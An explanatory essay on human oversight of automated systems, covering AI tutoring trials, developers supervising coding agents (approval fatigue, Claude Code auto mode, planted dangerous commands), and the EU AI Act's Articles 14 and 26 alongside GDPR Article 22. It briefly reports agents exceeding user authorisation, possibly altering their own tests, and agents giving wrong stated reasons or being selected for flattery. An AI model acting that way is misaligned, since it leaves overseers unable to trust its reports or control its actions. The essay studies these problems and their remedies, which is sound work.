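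GPT Tutor prevented the harm but did not produce a gain. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to produce one with NUMI, a mathematics program they tested on more than 6,000 students aged roughly 11 to 14 in Tennessee. Every student had videos, practice problems and worked solutions. Half also had an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. If a student did not know how to begin, the tutor offered two possible first steps, one based on a common misunderstanding, and the student had to choose. After a mistake, the tutor led the student through the problem in stages, while students without the tutor saw the solution.

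The researchers also wanted students to have a reason to use this help, so the program required a random half of each group to give three correct answers in a row before moving on. Under this rule, a student who copied one answer would still have to answer the next problem correctly.

On its own, the rule raised the share of students who got three problems right in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points. It did not improve their results on a test a week later, so three similar correct answers in a row were evidently a poor sign of lasting knowledge. The AI tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer problems, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor did about three percentage points better on the later test question that matched the first exercise. They did no better on the matching question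 from a topic they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice and not from the AI group having more able students.

The three-point gain is small and fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. It also rests on a single test question, chosen from several possible comparisons. According to FutureEd, the study had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal by August 2026. In the experiment's favour, it tested students after a week instead of a few minutes, and it compared the tutor with a good program without AI, which is a more demanding comparison than a textbook. The gain was also about as large as the benefit of the practice session itself, which lasted less than an hour.

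The same idea can apply to shared control of a vehicle. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed driving assistance that steers learners towards situations they can handle with help but not yet alone. It estimates how much a learner could gain from a situation *s* as

expected score from *s* with assistance − expected score from *s* without it

The difference between performance with and without assistance is small when a situation is easy or so hard that assistance barely helps. The system balances this difference against safe driving and reduces its help where the difference is large, so that learners feel the effects of their own steering. In simulator experiments with 60 people learning to race or park, unaided skill improved by up to seven times as much as with ordinary shared steering, and learners had half as many collisions as people practising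 alone. The sevenfold figure is the best case, and it may be due as much to poor learning with ordinary shared steering as to good learning with the new system.

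## Software agents: supervising work faster than one can read it

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had a chat assistant, which answers one question at a time. An AI agent can take on a whole task, change dozens of files and run commands on the programmer's computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller. These developers are still responsible for the code, so supervision is now much of their job.

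### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a feature that lets customers change the delivery address on an order. She can see her instruction and any standing rules she has written, such as a list of files the agent must never delete, and she decides how much the agent may do without asking. She can't see how it will fill the gaps in her instruction. She forgets to mention that an address must not change once the parcel has left the warehouse, because this is obvious to her. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, and several described problems like this.

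The agent then offers a plan to add a form, update the order record and write some tests. She can read this in a minute and correct it before any code exists. The developers in the interviews put a lot of effort into this stage, splitting tasks into small pieces, asking the agent why it had proposed a particular structure, or writing the central lines of code themselves. Reading the plan is her best chance to notice the forgotten rule, but every step looks sensible.

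As it works, the agent asks the user for permission to run a command or modify a file. The user can allow the request, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that type. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of these requests show only the command, on a single line. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A refusal is also ambiguous, because the user may object to this one command or to the whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues argue in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that permission systems should distinguish the two.

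While the agent edits, a log shows its actions and stated reasons, and the developer can stop it at any point. Most of the 17 developers rarely watched, probably because their small tasks finished quickly. The stated reasons could also be wrong. One developer found that an agent corrected halfway through did not recover, and preferred to stop it and start again.

The agent then runs the tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as expected, and reports that they all pass. She can read the tests, add more or accept the result. But if the agent wrote the tests from her instruction, they leave out the same case the instruction did, which is changing the address on an order that has already shipped.

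In the final review, she sees every line the agent added or removed but not its other actions, so a command that exposed a password might leave no trace there. If she accepts the change, she submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. If she asks for a correction, she has to check everything again, because the agent may have altered other parts. The forgotten rule could get through all of these stages because nothing on the screen would draw her attention to it, just as nothing draws attention to a cancer that a screening program leaves unmarked.

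### The shortcuts developers take

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts in the final review. They judged the work by its plan, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. A developer who judges the work by its plan assumes that the agent followed it. One interviewee read the plan and the result but did not care what happened in between. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee the tests.

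One developer used an agent to release a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said every line of the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Comparing their work can catch a random slip by one agent, but both could miss the rule about dispatched parcels because neither was told about it.

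The shortcuts these developers took varied with the project. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers, and held the interviews in July and August 2025. Watching an agent work may matter more on tasks longer than those the developers described.

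### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

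If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic had this done with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

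The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with fatigue, though testers who got through more requests may have been less careful from the start. They also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. In its earlier test, however, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic conceded that the change is arguably for the worse for someone who checks every request carefully.

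In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so ignorance of the danger does not fully explain the habit. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests, which could account for the difference.

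People can write rules for an agent in advance, when they have time to think, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that such rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. The study had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the unauthorised actions had a person's explicit approval. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

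In a study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams. Automatic approval moves the user from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where nothing happens without approval, to the levels where the person can only override the agent. This may be the better use of limited attention, as long as the person notices when to interrupt.

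### When output doubled at one company

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to producing 10,000 to 20,000 after adopting agents. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take more than 37 hours, or a full working week.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how an entire mid-sized software firm dealt with this problem, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

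| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, partly because more people were submitting them. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Human reviewing increased, but far more slowly than the code, and most of each reviewer's extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

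Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the growth it caused. Their more cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 50%. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But people undo a change only when they notice a fault, and these measures miss working code that will be hard to modify later. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which made it an unusually favourable place to use AI-written code.

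Evidence from open-source software is harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though somebody may have read them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI research projects, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific users account for much of it.

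### What people say about their own attention

Records of approvals and comments do not show how hard people were thinking, so researchers have also asked them. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI in their jobs. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, workers with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, most developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. Both can be true, because deciding whether someone else's code is right takes more thought than the routine parts of typing code.

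A survey like Lee and colleagues' can't establish that confidence causes people to think less. Workers may feel confident because the task is easy and needs less thought. The survey also can't show whether their work got worse, since people can't report errors they didn't notice. People misjudge even simpler things about their own work. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which programmers reviewed AI-written code differently from how they had said they would.

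### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's point that automation removes the practice people need to take over. The table groups the steps of the argument by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Step | Main evidence | Is it about agents? |
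|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than users can follow while doing their own work | Developers' accounts, reports of approval fatigue | Yes |
| Users therefore rely on shortcuts | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, studies of chatbots | Yes, but from a small sample |
| Delegating the work weakens the skills needed to check it | Research on older automation and chatbots | Not directly |
| Users who no longer take part lose situation awareness and intervene badly | Research on older automation, some developers' accounts | Mostly not |
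| Careless approvals become training data, which favours agents whose work is easy to approve | Research on chatbots that flatter their users | No, this is a prediction |

The claim that oversight makes the overseer less skilled depends mainly on the third step, which has the least direct support. Part of that support comes from the study of brain activity during essay writing, and other researchers have challenged its analysis. The developers in the interviews said they understood agent-written code less well than their own, but a programmer can be unfamiliar with a piece of code without having lost skill. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own projects, which also differs from losing skill.

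There is some experimental evidence for that narrower loss. The case study of AI-written software cites an experiment in which people using coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less. When they later had to extend it without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. This matters for oversight even if nobody's general skill has declined, because whoever has to repair the shop's order system needs to understand it.

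Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that would be useful even if the third step is wrong. Overseers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, do some work without AI, and take turns reviewing. Employers could plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. Planted errors also let employers monitor their staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use the results to judge performance. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

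### Do the older findings still apply?

Two steps of this argument rely heavily on research into older automation. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, question whether that research applies to generative AI. They argue that the evidence for effects such as the lumberjack effect comes exclusively from studies of trained operators in bounded domains, whereas generative AI gathers and analyses information, then chooses and produces an answer, for almost anyone on almost any subject. They leave open whether the effects will persist, grow stronger or change.

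"Exclusively" is hard to reconcile with the laboratory experiments on the lumberjack effect, because most participants were novices, unless it means only that participants had practised the experimental task. The point about bounded tasks is stronger. An autopilot does a limited number of things, and instructors can list many of the ways it can fail. A coding agent may work on payments in the morning and a database in the afternoon, so its user has less chance to learn where it tends to go wrong.

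*Ironies of Generative AI* argues instead that research on aviation, driving and intelligence work had already described the problems people now have with generative AI. One is that users switch from producing work to evaluating it. Another is that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

The findings about attention seem the most likely to carry over to software agents, because they depend more on people than on the machine. The testers' falling refusal rate resembles what earlier researchers found when people monitored equipment that seldom failed. The findings about fading skill are less certain to apply. A developer who no longer types code may still design software, question plans and diagnose faults, and nobody has followed such developers long enough to know which abilities decline.

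Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and because agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. Still, the experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often had adapted in at least one useful way.

### The case against reading every line

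Some developers see no reason to keep the old kind of review. Programmers already rely on compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions that almost nobody reads. Human review was never complete protection either, since reviewers struggled to understand one another's changes long before agents existed. A fair comparison sets automated checks against a busy reviewer late in the day. On that comparison, the automated check did far better in Anthropic's experiment, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when AI took over much of the reviewing.

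The comparison with compilers is only partly right. A compiler follows the exact rules of a programming language. According to the case study of AI-written software, agents have to guess what an incomplete instruction means and may even modify their own tests. Automated review also creates work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid, and the results did not support the claim that AI review solves the problem of review volume.

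Automated checking is easiest to justify when someone can state in advance what counts as a mistake and can undo the damage if the check fails. "Never send passwords outside the company" is a rule that can be stated in advance, and software can apply it to the thousandth command as strictly as to the first. Even then, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automated checking is harder to justify when the mistake is in what the developer asked for. An automated reviewer given the same instruction as the agent has no way to detect that the shop can't redirect a parcel after it leaves.

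Developers seem willing to spend attention on questions they can answer. They reject plans far more often than commands, and 11 of the 21 users in *Hedwig* preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were firm limits on the agent, visible actions or reversible changes. The shop's developer could keep the agent away from live orders and let software check routine commands. She could use the time saved to read the plan and list the cases the tests must cover, but she would catch the missing rule only if she still knew how the warehouse worked.

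## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: making human oversight a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system. The Act, in force since August 2024, classifies programs that rank job applicants as high-risk, so employers in the EU that use them will soon have less choice about oversight than an online shop has about how closely its developers check an agent's code.

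A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess, such as a lift. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and public services. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission once estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

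### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the article as it stood in July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second says the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify some for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

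The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
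- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of these requires a person to approve each decision, so even a system that acts first and informs people afterwards could comply. The last item also works only if the system can stop in a safe state. A recruiter can pause a hiring program without harm, but the emergency on flight 447 began when the autopilot disconnected.

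The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match may do the most harm.

The powers to override and stop a system depend on someone having a moment to use them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, doubt that AI agents allow this. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers, declines or passes on dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she saves little time, and if she only reviews the overall pattern later, she may discover a harm too late. They propose that she decide in advance on rules, values and the conditions under which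 the agent should consult her, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. They argue that this approach fits Article 14. However, in the study of an agent's simulated day of work, such rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action did, though nobody had months to revise them.

### Why the Act mentions automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. The drafting history gives little explanation for this. The European Parliament had warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement and lose chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The final text refers to automation bias but leaves out the warning about skills.

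Knowing about automation bias is a weak defence against it. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit knew that the computer could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a research review which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even among experts. Laux and Ruschemeier reject a reading of Article 14 under which providers need only put a warning on the screen, because the article's first paragraph requires oversight to be effective. They think providers must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely.

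It would be hard to prove that a provider had failed to do so. A recruiter who confirms a program's mistaken rejection may have deferred to the program or made the same mistake herself. A single decision rarely shows which, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the times of decisions. A recruiter who confirmed 300 rejections in ten minutes, for example, spent an average of two seconds on each.

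The Act also omits the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's good advice. Providers might therefore design systems that encourage this error, because it is less likely to bring a penalty. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep power away from machines. The people affected may object to that choice, especially the Kentucky defendants whom judges jailed against a tool's recommendation.

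### The deploying organisation's part

*Article 26* of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and anyone who uses a listed system to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

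These duties only partly match the causes of over-reliance. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls how many cases each overseer handles, how tired they get and whether anyone holds them to account. Yet Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers must have meant Article 26 to cover the bias too, since they considered it important enough to include. An overseer's "support" under Article 26 would then include a manageable workload. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it.

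Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, but Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people keep their skills when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could manage if an automated check became unavailable. A recruiter might be competent when the firm installs the program and much less so after five years of confirming its rankings.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

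These duties were due to apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the December 2027 date applies to employment systems. According to a European Parliament summary, the delay gives time for the necessary standards and other support to be ready.

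The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for public comment in May. The guidelines are not binding and deal with which systems are high-risk. Later guidance will cover oversight and the other requirements. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that involving a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee sign off each result.

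A general chatbot may also be high-risk under the draft if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. An employer that turns an ordinary AI system into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a gap in the classification. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. A program that flags unusual grades after a teacher has marked an exam might qualify, but the teacher may simply change a flagged grade to agree with the program. The provider judges whether the exemption applies, and Article 14's safeguards against automation bias do not cover systems outside the high-risk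 class.

Detailed rules on oversight are still in draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a proposed European standard, was open for comment until 7 October 2026. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, how much time an overseer has to react, and cases where nobody could intervene in time. If the final standard keeps the testing clause, providers will find it harder to treat a printed warning as enough.

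### When a score is already a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), addresses the same problem by giving rights to the people affected. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

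The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) made it much harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by adding an employee who formally makes the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, the company told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

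The court applied three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore the automated decision, even though a bank employee could in principle have ignored it.

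Otherwise, nobody might have had to explain the refusal. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that SCHUFA could withhold the details because it did not make the decision, and that the bank did not have them. The lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not ban credit scores. According to the National Law Review, it left the German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

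The ruling's test is based on how much a score influences the outcome. As with Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility, it is therefore hard to use the test to distinguish a loan officer who agrees with the score after careful study from one who never opens a file. The court also did not set a threshold for heavy reliance. Following the score in "almost all cases" was enough, but a lender that follows it in 80% of cases can't be sure whether that counts.

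Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This could happen if its overseer had the training, the authority and a working override button but almost always followed the system's score.

### The case against relying on a person

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules may do harm. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people are often unable to perform the oversight required of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can blame the overseer when something goes wrong, so the law makes that person a moral crumple zone.

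The evidence supports Green's first point for many tasks, but not all. Allegheny County's call workers, who could open the records behind a score, made up for many scores that were too low. Green's objection is strongest where overseers have little or nothing to judge by except the machine's output, as with the Patriot crews.

Green would replace trust in the individual overseer with institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and show evidence that people can carry out any oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Under such a rule, Australia's government would have had to defend averaging people's annual income before it sent out any debt notices. But the review would have depended on honest information, which officials did not always give. The procedure also suits governments better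 than private employers, who do not answer to voters.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), agree that adding a person often fails, but place more of the blame on vague instructions. They argue that the law should regulate the whole arrangement, because a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone. Lawmakers, they say, instead add a person on the assumption that people are good at what machines do badly. The law should also specify the person's job, which might be to correct errors, take over in a breakdown, slow the process down, justify decisions, accept responsibility or treat the affected person with dignity.

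A recruiter who has to catch errors needs time and independent information, whereas one who only has to accept responsibility needs neither. This makes the second role easy to create and unfair to the person in it. Article 14 is mainly about preventing harm, which suggests that the recruiter's role is to correct errors and stop a failing system. A regulator could therefore ask how many errors the recruiter catches.

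Human oversight may also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to the overseer's average accuracy. Someone refused a job or a loan can explain a circumstance the form didn't cover, and an overseer with authority can reopen the case. Finding one mistake among a thousand files is hard, but checking a file is much easier when the applicant has written to say that the program misread a date. An overseer who is bad at finding mistakes unprompted may still be good at reviewing complaints.

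The argument from dignity is that people deserve to be heard by a person before a serious decision, even if this doesn't change the outcome. Neither argument justifies a meaningless signature. Robodebt gave people a way to object, but many could not use it effectively. A hearing before someone who can't change the result may be more insulting than being told honestly that a computer decided.

### Which remedies have evidence

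One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people, along with two other designs that showed the advice only on request or after a wait. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding thought. This is good evidence that the order and timing of advice matter, but it comes from a short online task. A firm whose recruiters judged every application first would also lose most of the program's time savings.

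Planted errors give an organisation a set of cases where it knows the right answer, which it usually lacks. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. The results can be poor, as when few of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command. Planted errors might also keep people alert by making failures less rare, but that experiment did not measure this.

Judging one person takes many planted errors. If an overseer catches 14 out of 20, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 90%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side would take more than 300 planted errors. An organisation can therefore learn more by pooling a whole team's results than by ranking its members. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or people will only learn to spot the planted ones.

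Measuring performance on real cases avoids that problem but requires agreement on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75% and the program fails the test. With only ten women and ten men applying, that gap is one person and could easily be chance, though with a thousand of each it could hardly be. Even then, failing the provider's test would not prove illegal discrimination, which courts judge in context. An overseer may therefore be unsure whether she has found an error.

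Rules requiring scheduled practice have the longest record. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed American reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every operator takes an annual operating test. An American airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. But pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, so the study can't show how much a particular amount of practice would help.

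Rules that require a set amount of practice can also fail to maintain the skill that matters. A pilot can meet a requirement for three landings while using the autopilot for nearly everything else. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why an organisation may not arrange enough practice of its own accord. Human skill adds less while a very good automated checker is working, so maintaining less of it makes financial sense. The figures in their example come from the model's assumptions, not from real firms. In normal operation, a firm with a better checker catches 99.3% of errors and a firm with a weaker one catches 86.8%. When the checker fails, the first firm catches only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. The first firm could raise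 its 21.5% to 50.6% by telling its staff to flag more doubtful cases, but false alarms would rise from 5% to 20%.

Training that starts after a failure comes too late for the first cases. Suppose a team loses 10% of its skill each month, and new training takes effect in the fourth month. Its existing skill shrinks three times before then, so to have a required level of 1 in the third month it must start with

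1 / 0.9³ = 1.37

or 37% more than it needs. The World Economic Forum's website published an opinion article, *The oversight paradox*, which wants the law to require a demonstrated ability to override a system and regular work without it. Article 26 does not expressly require either, although a regulator could treat both as part of "competence".

### One employer, one thousand applications

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications. A program scores them and recommends 100 people for interview. It wrongly rejects 40 strong candidates because it treats an employment gap as a lack of skill. A trained recruiter with authority to override the program has ten hours to review its results. The table shows how the provider and the firm might meet each part of Article 14's fourth paragraph.

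| The recruiter must be able to | Possible safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | A report on the program's known weaknesses | Nobody has tested it on career gaps |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and a warning beside each score | She still follows most scores |
| Interpret the output | A list of what lowered each score | "Little recent experience" sounds like a good reason |
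| Override | A button that adds a rejected applicant | She never opens the rejected files |
| Stop | A button that suspends the ranking | She sees no reason to use it |

If someone discovers the problem, these safeguards let the recruiter stop the program, require the firm to act on the risk, and provide logs that help it find other affected applicants. Without the Act, a firm could buy a system that offered no explanation and no way to reverse a result.

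But the safeguards do not ensure that anyone discovers the problem. If the recruiter read all 1,000 files, she would have 36 seconds for each. She will probably spend six minutes on each of the 100 recommended applicants instead. That may remove some weak candidates, but it can't help the 40 strong ones among the 900 rejected.

She could instead spend five of her ten hours reading 50 randomly chosen rejected files without seeing their scores, which would give her about a 90% chance of reading at least one of the 40. She would need enough experience to recognise a strong candidate, and one case might look like an isolated mistake, but repeating the check for each vacancy could reveal the pattern. Article 14 does not specifically require this check, but a firm that took effective oversight seriously would have good reason to adopt it.

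The GDPR may matter more to the 900 rejected applicants. The EU court noted in its ruling that automated decisions can include online recruitment without human intervention. If nobody opens the rejected files, the program has in effect made the decision, whatever authority the recruiter has on paper. The firm would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and if it relied on contract or consent, a rejected applicant could ask a person to look again. The applicant could then explain, for example, a two-year gap that the program had misjudged. The AI Act helps by requiring the firm to tell applicants that it uses such a system, but applicants who do not suspect a mistake have little reason to ask for a review.
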